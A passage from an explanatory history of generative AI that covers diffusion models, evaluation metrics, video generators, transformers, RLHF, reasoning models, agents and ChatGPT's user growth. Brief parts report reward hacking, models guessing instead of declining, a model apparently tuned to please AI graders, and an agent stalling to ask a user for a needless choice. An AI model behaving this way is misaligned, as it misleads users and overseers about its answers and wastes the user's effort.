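The original theory weighted the errors at each step differently. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights, so training concentrated less on removing barely visible noise and more on recovering shapes from heavy noise. The pictures became much better, although the model's estimates of how probable real pictures are became slightly worse. They also found that most of the information in a picture describes details that people cannot see, which helps explain why the probability scores of 2014 were a poor guide to how good a face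 looked.

This model was slower than a GAN because it ran its network 1,000 times per picture, while a GAN runs its generator once. Later methods needed far fewer steps.

### Steering a picture with words

Researchers had already built GANs that generated images from captions, including the one in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016). These GANs worked on narrow subjects such as birds and flowers, and mode collapse limited the variety of their images. Generating a picture of almost anything on request required linking a much wider range of words and pictures.

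OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), supplied that link. It has one network that turns pictures into vectors and another that does the same for text, trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. As *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and considers all $N \times N$ combinations of pictures and texts. Four pairs give four correct combinations and 12 wrong ones. Training moves the vectors in each correct combination closer together and the others apart, much as FaceNet did with photographs of the same person.

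CLIP is a classifier whose labels can be any text, so it can score how well an unfinished picture matches a request. Backpropagation then computes how to change the picture, or the list of random numbers it is generated from, to raise the score. This method can produce odd results when used alone, because some changes raise the score without making the picture look more like the request.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered diffusion with a classifier trained on noisy ImageNet pictures. At each step, the classifier nudges the picture towards the requested label. A stronger nudge gives clearer examples of the label but less variety. With this guidance, their model beat the best GANs on standard quality scores while covering more of the variety in the training photographs. It matched a leading GAN with as few as 25 steps.

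The quality scores came from image classifiers. Ho and Salimans (2022) noted in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that following another classifier's corrections might therefore raise the scores by exploiting classifiers' weaknesses rather than by making better images. They removed the extra classifier and got a similar trade-off between quality and variety, which suggests that the improvement was real.

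During training, their method deletes the label from some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a label and without one. When it generates a picture, the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Here $c$ is the label and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. If the prediction for one pixel is 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it, a strength of 3 gives 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes the version for captions, in which an empty caption replaces the missing label. According to *Generative Models* (2026), this kind of guidance gives much better pictures than guidance by a classifier, which can ignore most of what is in a picture.

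OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021, on the same day as CLIP. DALL-E represented a picture as a sequence of 1,024 codes and, without using diffusion, predicted them one after another, as a language model predicts words. DALL-E 2, announced in April 2022, predicted a CLIP picture vector from the caption and then used diffusion to generate a picture that matched the vector.

Diffusion on full-size pictures took a lot of computation, because the network had to process every pixel at every step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, which consists of one network that compresses a picture and another that restores it. The diffusion model works only on the compressed version, and the second network then restores the full picture. Cross-attention layers, a component of the transformer networks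 used for language, connect the words of the request to parts of the picture.

Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, uses this design. It compresses a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a 48th as many. The company let anyone download the weights, and the model ran on a good home graphics card. By September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1, with 7 billion weights, was making high-quality pictures on a home graphics card in under 30 seconds, as Martindale (2026) reported in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*.

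### Scoring pictures with a classifier

From 2017, most researchers compared image generators by their Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A program runs thousands of photographs and thousands of generated pictures through Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that it computes just before it chooses a label. FID compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those numbers in the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

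$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

In words, it is the squared distance between the two averages, plus a measure of how much the variation in features differs between the two sets. A lower score is better. With only one feature, it would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 5 in photographs, with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 in generated pictures, with a standard deviation of 1, the score is 1 + 1 = 2. A collapsed generator that always produced a value of 5 would match the photographs' average but score 4, because its standard deviation would be 0.

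FID scores made it easy to distinguish a bad generator from a good one, but small differences between good ones meant much less. In 2020, a model by Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than a version of StyleGAN2 at 3.26. Both scores came from comparing generated images with the training photographs, as was usual. When Ho and colleagues compared the same model's images with the test photographs, it scored 5.24, a difference of about 2 points and over 20 times the gap between the two models.

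FID can also be misleading about where progress came from. StyleGAN lowered the score for faces from 8.04 to 4.40, but more than three-quarters of that gain came from longer training and better settings, which had already brought the score down to 5.25 before Karras and colleagues added any of the new design.

FID also doesn't measure whether a picture matches the request, so a perfect picture of a dog counts just as much when the user asked for a cat. And it measures only what a classifier of 1,000 object types detects. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 measures with people's judgements of realism. None matched those judgements closely, and FID failed to reflect how realistic people found the pictures from diffusion models. By then, whether FID was falling or flat was only weak evidence of whether pictures were still improving.

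### Whether people can spot the fakes

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested whether people could distinguish 400 StyleGAN2 faces from 400 photographs of real people. Each of 315 participants judged 128 of the faces, and their average accuracy was 48.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A second group of 219 people, who learned what flaws to look for and got feedback after each answer, averaged 59.0%. A third group rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones, at 4.82 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale.

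The researchers had left out synthetic faces with obvious flaws, so the test measured how convincing selected StyleGAN2 faces were, not how often the generator produced convincing ones. People who make fake profiles can also discard bad images, so the selection was realistic in that respect.

Later AI-generated pictures showed far more than faces. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 players of an online quiz. Players were right 62% of the time, doing best on portraits of people and worst on landscapes. This higher figure does not mean that fakes had become easier to spot, because the quiz mixed many subjects and generators and did not screen its players or pictures in the same way.

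*Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which 13 production professionals compared photographs with pictures from several models and chose the ones they preferred. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall, but neither clearly won when the two were compared directly. The panel was small, and Everypixel, which ran the test, sells AI image generation. The test also measured preference, not whether people mistook generated pictures for photographs.

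### Images and video in late 2026

Human votes have largely replaced FID in public rankings. On the website Arena, users see results from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 entered the image ranking in 11th place in late November with 1,296 points, the highest position of any Chinese model, according to IT之家's Chinese weekly report on these rankings, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). On another voting site, Design Arena, SenseNova U1 Pro ranked sixth for both making and editing images, behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2.x models, according to EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings*.

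Elo ratings have no ceiling, so they do not saturate as FID did. But they only compare models with one another. If every model improved by the same amount, the ratings would not change, so they cannot show how fast the whole field is improving.

Video generators apply diffusion to a whole block of frames at once. Thirty seconds of video at 24 frames per second is 720 frames, and a face or a falling cup has to stay consistent through all of them. Compression matters even more for video than for Stable Diffusion's images, because at 4K resolution those 720 frames contain about 18 billion numbers. OpenAI drew wide attention to the field in February 2024 with Sora, which made clips of up to a minute. In November 2026, about half a year after closing Sora, OpenAI appeared to be preparing to bring it back, according to DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026).

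Other companies had made progress in the meantime. According to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), sound was a standard feature by November and clips typically ran 15 to 30 seconds. A model with downloadable weights ranked among the top three in a blind vote run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced Seedance 2.5, which generates 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass and can then extend it. Users can give it up to 30 pictures, 10 video clips and 10 sound clips as references. IT之家 reported that Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 came sixth and seventh in Arena's video ranking for the second week of November, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 came eighth.

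Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, produces 30-second clips in 4K. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* reports that a competitor, Vidu Q4 Preview, launched in October at prices from 0.09 yuan a second, so a minute of video can cost less than a US dollar. A 4K frame has only about eight times as many pixels as the generated faces of 2017. Resolution stopped growing rapidly nearly a decade ago, and progress since then has mostly been in variety, control, motion and sound.

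The low prices do not include failed attempts. For *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, DoNews tested Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0, and spent about 100 yuan on just a few videos. The article also lists complaints from people who make videos for a living. The main character's face changes from one shot to the next, noodles twirl unconvincingly around chopsticks, and the Chinese characters on shop signs are gibberish. Products often come out wrong even when the user supplies a picture to copy. Fight scenes are particularly hard because blows seem to have no force.

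Some users now avoid these problems by having a general-purpose model write a program that draws the video. DoNews describes people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write the code for an animation, find material, add a voice and assemble the result, in one case for about two dollars. The pictures are less lifelike than a diffusion model's, but users can change a colour or a caption by editing a few lines of code instead of regenerating the whole clip, which may change the character's face.

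## How text prediction became chatbots and agents

Claude Opus 5.5, which some people use to write animation code, is a language model. It writes code by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, as much weaker models did years ago. Later models have far more weights, learn from far more text, and go through further training in which people or computer programs judge their answers.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

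Language models work on tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. The list of tokens usually comes from byte-pair encoding, a method that starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. In English, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and then "th" and "e" into "the". After tens of thousands of merges, most common words are single tokens, while an unusual surname takes several.

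Earlier translation programs had fixed lists of whole words. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) includes a program's translation of a sentence about Ulrich Hackenberg, an Audi board member, in which a marker for an unknown word replaces his surname. Tokens solve this problem because a model can spell out any name in fragments.

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens that actually came next:

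$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, $e^L$. Suppose a text reads "The cat sat down". After "The", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.08, then "sat" 0.2 and "down" 0.5. The losses are 2.53, 1.61 and 0.69, which average 1.61, so the perplexity is $e^{1.61}$, or 5. On average, the model did as well as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time.

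A perplexity of 1 would mean the model predicted every token with certainty, which is impossible for ordinary text because most sentences could continue in several ways. Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way, because short fragments are easier to predict than whole words.

### Translation and the first attention mechanism

In 2014, most neural networks for language were recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and updated a list of numbers after each. Sutskever and colleagues used one such network to read an English sentence and another to write the French translation. The second network received only the first one's final list, which contained 8,000 numbers however long the sentence was.

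Researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Five of these networks combined scored 34.8, against 33.3 for a conventional system that pieced together stored phrases. When Sutskever and colleagues fed in the English words in reverse order, their score in one comparison rose from 25.9 to 30.6. They attributed this to the first English words now being close to the first French ones, which made the connection between them easier to learn.

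In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that encoding a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers limited translation quality. One of their test sentences described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". A network without attention began the translation well but ended with the French for "based on his state of health".

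Their solution, attention, keeps a separate vector $h_j$ for each English word. Before writing French word $i$, the network computes a new weighted average of them:

$$c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one, and the network learns how to set them. In translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put the most weight on "Area" when it wrote "zone", then moved back to "Economic" and "European". Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and scores no longer fell on long sentences. The larger networks of Sutskever and colleagues also handled long sentences well, so the fixed list made translating them harder but not impossible.

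### The transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part and built a network mainly from attention. In their design, the transformer, each token gathers information from the other tokens in the same text. One attention step works as follows:

1. The network turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers and adds numbers that encode its position, since attention alone ignores word order.
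2. It multiplies each vector by three learned tables of weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value.
3. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with every token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token.
4. It divides the scores by a constant and applies softmax, so that they become weights that sum to one.
5. The token's new vector is the average of all the values, using those weights.

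In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values stacked in $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole calculation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was tired," the query for "it" might score 3 with the key for "animal", 1 with the key for "street" and very little with any other key. Softmax would then give "animal" a weight of 0.88 and "street" 0.12, so the new vector for "it" would mostly carry information about the animal. Training finds tables of weights that produce useful scores.

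The constant $\sqrt{d_k}$ is the square root of the key length, which was 64, so it equals 8. If the numbers in a query and a key are random, with an average of 0 and a spread of 1, their score typically has a size of about 8. Softmax on scores that large gives nearly all the weight to one token, and the training corrections almost vanish. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ prevents this.

Each layer runs eight of these calculations in parallel, with different weights, so it can track several relationships between words at once. A small network then processes each token's vector separately. As in ResNet, each step adds its result to its input. The original transformer had one stack of layers to read a sentence and another to write the translation. GPT models use only the writing stack. It masks later tokens by giving them an attention weight of zero, so the model cannot copy the token it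 has to predict.

This design suits graphics chips (GPUs), which do thousands of multiplications at once, because a transformer processes all the words of a training text together, while a recurrent network must process them one at a time. Because of the mask, one pass over 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 predictions to learn from. A transformer still generates new text one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it.

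Comparing every pair of tokens takes a lot of computation in long texts. For $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, an attention layer takes about $n^2d$ operations and a recurrent layer about $nd^2$. With vectors of 512 numbers, an attention layer takes about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for 50 tokens, but four times as many for 2,048 tokens.

Vaswani and colleagues' larger transformer scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. An earlier system that combined several networks had scored 41.3 and used about 50 times as much training compute.

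### GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI trained a series of transformers to predict text and named them GPT, for "generative pre-trained transformer".

| Model | Announced | Weights | Training text | How users got it to do a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | 7,000 unpublished books | Trained it further on labelled examples |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | Wrote a suitable prompt |
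| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books | Put a few examples in the prompt |

Labelled examples were scarce, but ordinary text was plentiful. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues therefore trained GPT-1 on books first and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on each task. For a multiple-choice question, the model read the passage and the question with each possible answer, and a small added layer scored the combinations. GPT-1 achieved record scores on nine of 12 sets of tasks, but every task still needed its own labelled examples and training run.

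GPT-2 could attempt tasks without fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), varied web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks. A page might quote a French sentence and then translate it, so a model that learns to predict the page learns a little translation. GPT-2's translations and summaries were much worse than those of specialised systems. Its prose could stay coherent for a page or more, and on familiar subjects such as Brexit about half its attempts were reasonable, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI initially withheld the full model because it feared misuse.

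*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A user could type several English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word. The most likely continuation was the French for that word. Fine-tuning had usually required thousands of labelled examples for each task, while GPT-3 typically needed 10 to 100, which users could type themselves.

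The examples also showed the model what kind of answer the user wanted. In a test called LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% right when it continued the text without examples, partly because nothing indicated that the passage should end after one more word. With examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, it got 86.4%. Larger models made better use of examples. The same format lowered the score of the smallest model in the study, which had 125 million weights, by almost 20 percentage points.

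Examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 14.6% to 29.9%, but a smaller model with fine-tuning had reached 36.6%. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks from its pretraining. A software bug had also left some test questions in the training text. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the bug's effect on the scores and found it small for most tests.

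The Penn Treebank is a collection of text from before the modern internet. GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity on this text from 46.5 to 35.8, and GPT-3 lowered it further to 20.5. Loss fell smoothly as training compute rose, a pattern known as a scaling law.

### How human preferences produced ChatGPT

A model that only predicts text may not answer a question. If someone types "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", a plausible continuation is another question from a web forum. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked with 40 contractors to train GPT-3 to respond helpfully.

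The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings, the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

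$$p(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores two points more than B, the predicted probability is 0.88. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The resulting model, InstructGPT, came in several sizes. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The small version was much better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, though it did not know more. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

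Most of the contractors who judged the answers belonged to the group that had supplied the training data, so Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors who had supplied none of it. This second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said the training method was nearly the same, except that trainers now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The underlying model had finished pretraining early that year. Each time a user sends a message, the program gives the model the whole conversation as one text, with markers showing who wrote what, and the model predicts the next reply.

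ChatGPT often wrote convincing but false answers, and OpenAI gave three reasons this was hard to fix. Nothing in the reinforcement learning stage established what was true. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Human-written answers could mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, not on what the trainer knows. If a trainer writes a fact the model never learned, the model is trained to state things it has no basis for.

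### Reasoning models

A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token, which makes it hard to solve a long problem in a single step. A model asked for 17 × 24 may produce a wrong number of about the right size. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, both results become part of its input, and it only has to add them to get 408. Before reasoning models were developed, researchers had found that asking a model for intermediate steps improved its answers. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to write steps that lead to correct results.

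OpenAI released an early version of the first well-known reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult US school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%. Its accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem.

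OpenAI published few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, its model wrote 16 answers, each preceded by its reasoning. A simple program compared the final result with the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases. No person had to judge the reasoning. The training program then computed how much better each answer's reward $r_i$ was than the average for that question:

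$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard.

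The experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME at the start of training and 77.9% after 10,400 training steps. As training went on, its reasoning grew longer and it began to write "wait" and recheck earlier steps, although no one had given it examples of this.

DeepSeek avoided using neural reward models to judge this reasoning because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Simple rules are harder to exploit, but they work only where a program can check the answer. R1-Zero was weaker at writing and general questions, and its reasoning mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek corrected much of this in the released model, R1, by training it on example answers and human preferences. OpenAI found a similar pattern with the early version of o1, which people strongly preferred to GPT-4o for mathematics and programming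 but not for some writing tasks.

### How agents work

An agent combines a language model with a program that carries out some of what the model writes. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as searching the web, opening files and running commands. To fix a software bug, for example, the model might first write a request to run the software's tests. The program runs them and adds the error messages to the model's input. The model then requests a file, writes a correction and requests the tests again. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

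Even rare errors add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Error messages and failed tests give the model a chance to correct itself. A long job can also produce more text than a model can take in at once, so agents save notes in files or pass parts of the work to subagents, which are additional copies of a model, each with its own instructions.

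An agent's results therefore depend on the program as well as the model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores combinations of model and program. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's Codex program, scored 67 on a set of coding tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, scored about the same but cost more than twice as much per task.

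### What the strongest models do in late 2026

In 2024, o1 became the first model to beat experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two years later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its main index because top models were already scoring near the maximum. One of the replacements tests agents on the kind of office project that takes several weeks and involves many linked tasks and thousands of files.

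In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra led two tests, one of scientific research by agents and one of how well language models plan and act in the physical world. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as a model for the hardest projects and Sol as one for everyday work. Sol matched the score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

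These scores can be compared only within one version of the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in early September and about 57 in November, after Artificial Analysis made the tests harder.

The strongest models still guess when they could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis measures how often they do this on factual questions. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for the number of correct answers, but guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. If it answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would have answered 236 wrongly and declined 164. In the firm's October tests, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

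Rewards for checkable answers may contribute to this. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead loses as many points as a correct one gains, guessing helps only when the chance is above 50%. Models vary widely, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing, though a low rate is useful only in a model that also answers many questions correctly.

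Models can also solve difficult problems yet misunderstand simple requests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. He also thought it was too inclined to produce whatever an AI grader would score highly. He reported that most user feedback was negative, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

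The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an example from Theo Browne, who, while testing Astra before its release, asked it to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds. Astra managed a large group of subagents fairly well for two hours, then stopped for him to choose between two obscure file names for one subagent's video clips, which he had no way to do.

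## How fast chatbots gained users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and by 5 December it had more than a million registered users. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, report these figures from the company's records in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

The best-known early figure for ChatGPT, 100 million users by January 2023, is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS. They based it on website traffic data from the firm Similarweb, which showed about 13 million different visitors a day that month. The estimate is a monthly count, which includes anyone who visited even once in January, and OpenAI's weekly count reached 100 million only around November 2023. Many people probably tried ChatGPT once or twice and left, and Chatterji and colleagues found that use by the earliest group of users declined somewhat during 2023.

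OpenAI announced most of the later figures itself. The 800 million figure comes from the web page for its 2025 developer conference, where it wrote "800M+" (OpenAI, 2025), and the 900 million figure comes from its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced new investment. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives the figure for February 2025. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of 1.2 billion.

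| Date | ChatGPT users | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | over 1 million | Registered |
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly, estimated by UBS |
| November 2023 | over 100 million | Weekly, logged in |
| November 2024 | almost 350 million | Weekly, logged in |
| February 2025 | 400 million | Weekly |
| End of July 2025 | over 700 million | Weekly, with or without logging in |
| October 2025 | over 800 million | Weekly |
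| February 2026 | over 900 million | Weekly |
| July or August 2026 | 1 billion | Weekly |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly |

The date when ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users is slightly uncertain. On 31 July, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) gave "more than one billion active users" without specifying a period. On 13 August, OpenAI (2026) gave the same number as a weekly count for all its products together. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gave it for ChatGPT alone. Including the other products makes little difference, because Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had only 1.6 million weekly users in February. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 and was about seven months late, as The Information first reported from internal company figures.

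### Growth rates

The weekly user count doubled from 400 million to 800 million in about eight months of 2025. It then grew by half, to 1.2 billion, in just under 12 months. Growth by half is $\log_2 1.5$, or 0.585, of a doubling, so the doubling time was about 20 months. The average monthly gain also fell, from about 50 million users to about 34 million.

Growth rates over shorter periods are much less reliable, because companies announce round numbers at times that suit them. By the announced figures, the doubling time was 34 months between February and July 2026 but less than eight months between July and September. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) put the gain of 200 million users in two months in its headline. But if "more than one billion" at the end of July was 1.08 billion, the doubling time for those two months was 13 months. OpenAI was still giving 1.2 billion in early November,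 and "over 1.2 billion" in December.

These figures also count accounts and browsers rather than people. Chatterji and colleagues explain that OpenAI identifies logged-in users by email address and everyone else by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Somebody who has two accounts, or who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in, therefore counts twice. OpenAI has allowed use without an account since April 2024, but it is unclear when the company began to include those visitors in its public figures, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Part of the doubling in 2025 may come from including them.

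An independent estimate suggests that the totals are roughly right. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to BTW Media's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly app users*. At the time, OpenAI counted between 900 million and a billion weekly users.

### The S-shaped curve of adoption

New products often spread along an S-shaped curve. At first, each user introduces the product to other people, and growth is nearly exponential. Later, most of the people who might want it already have it, and the total levels off. The simplest such curve is the logistic curve:

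$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ is the growth rate at the very start. Suppose the ceiling is 2 billion and $r$ is 10% a month. At 100 million users, the total grows by 9.5% a month, or 9.5 million people. At a billion it grows by 5%, or 50 million people. At 1.8 billion it grows by 1%, or 18 million people.

Percentage growth thus falls from the beginning, so a fall does not mean that the ceiling is near. The number of people added each month peaks halfway to the ceiling. ChatGPT added fewer users per month in the year after October 2025 than in the months before it, which would fit a product past its halfway point.

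However, the ceiling is very hard to estimate from data like these. ChatGPT grew by about 8.7% a month between February and October 2025, when it had around 600 million users, and by 2.1% a month between February and July 2026, when it had around 950 million. On a logistic curve, percentage growth falls in a straight line as users increase. Extending the line through those two points gives a ceiling of just under 1.1 billion, but two months later OpenAI announced 1.2 billion users.

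The number of potential users can also grow. OpenAI added a cheaper subscription called Go and began to show advertisements to people who pay little or nothing, which helps it offer ChatGPT in poorer countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023 the number of users has grown fastest, relative to where it started, in Africa and Asia. The worldwide total combines countries where adoption began at different times, and growth may be slowing in some while it is still fast in others. Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025) says that OpenAI expected 2.6 billion weekly users by 2030. To reach that number from 1.2 billion, users would need to double in almost four years.

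### Facebook and other services

Facebook took more than eight and a half years to reach a billion monthly users, counting from its launch on 4 February 2004 to Mark Zuckerberg's announcement on 4 October 2012. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives 103 months, but a report carried by CTV News gives six years.

At first, however, only Harvard students could join Facebook. It opened to anyone aged 13 or over with an email address in September 2006, six years before it reached a billion users. Counting from 2006 is arguably fairer, since ChatGPT was open to the public from its first day, but ChatGPT was faster from either starting date.

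| Service | Counted from | Months to a billion users | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | September 2023 | 20 | Monthly |
| Google Gemini | March 2023 | about 41 | Monthly |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | about 44 | Weekly |
| TikTok | September 2017 | 49 | Monthly |
| Facebook, from public opening | September 2006 | about 72 | Monthly |
| Instagram | October 2010 | 92 | Monthly |
| Facebook, from launch | February 2004 | 103 | Monthly |

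A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, because it leaves out people who used the service that month but not that week. By Sensor Tower's monthly estimate, ChatGPT took about 42 months, seven fewer than TikTok. The comparison is rough, because TikTok's count leaves out Douyin, the Chinese version of the app, but includes the users TikTok gained when it absorbed another app, Musical.ly, in 2018. For its first two and a half years, TikTok had more users than ChatGPT did at the same age.

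Later products also had far more potential users. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that about 2.5 billion people were online in 2012 and about 6 billion are now. Facebook's first billion users were around 40% of everyone online at the time, while ChatGPT's were around 17%.

### Gemini, Meta AI and the effect of bundling

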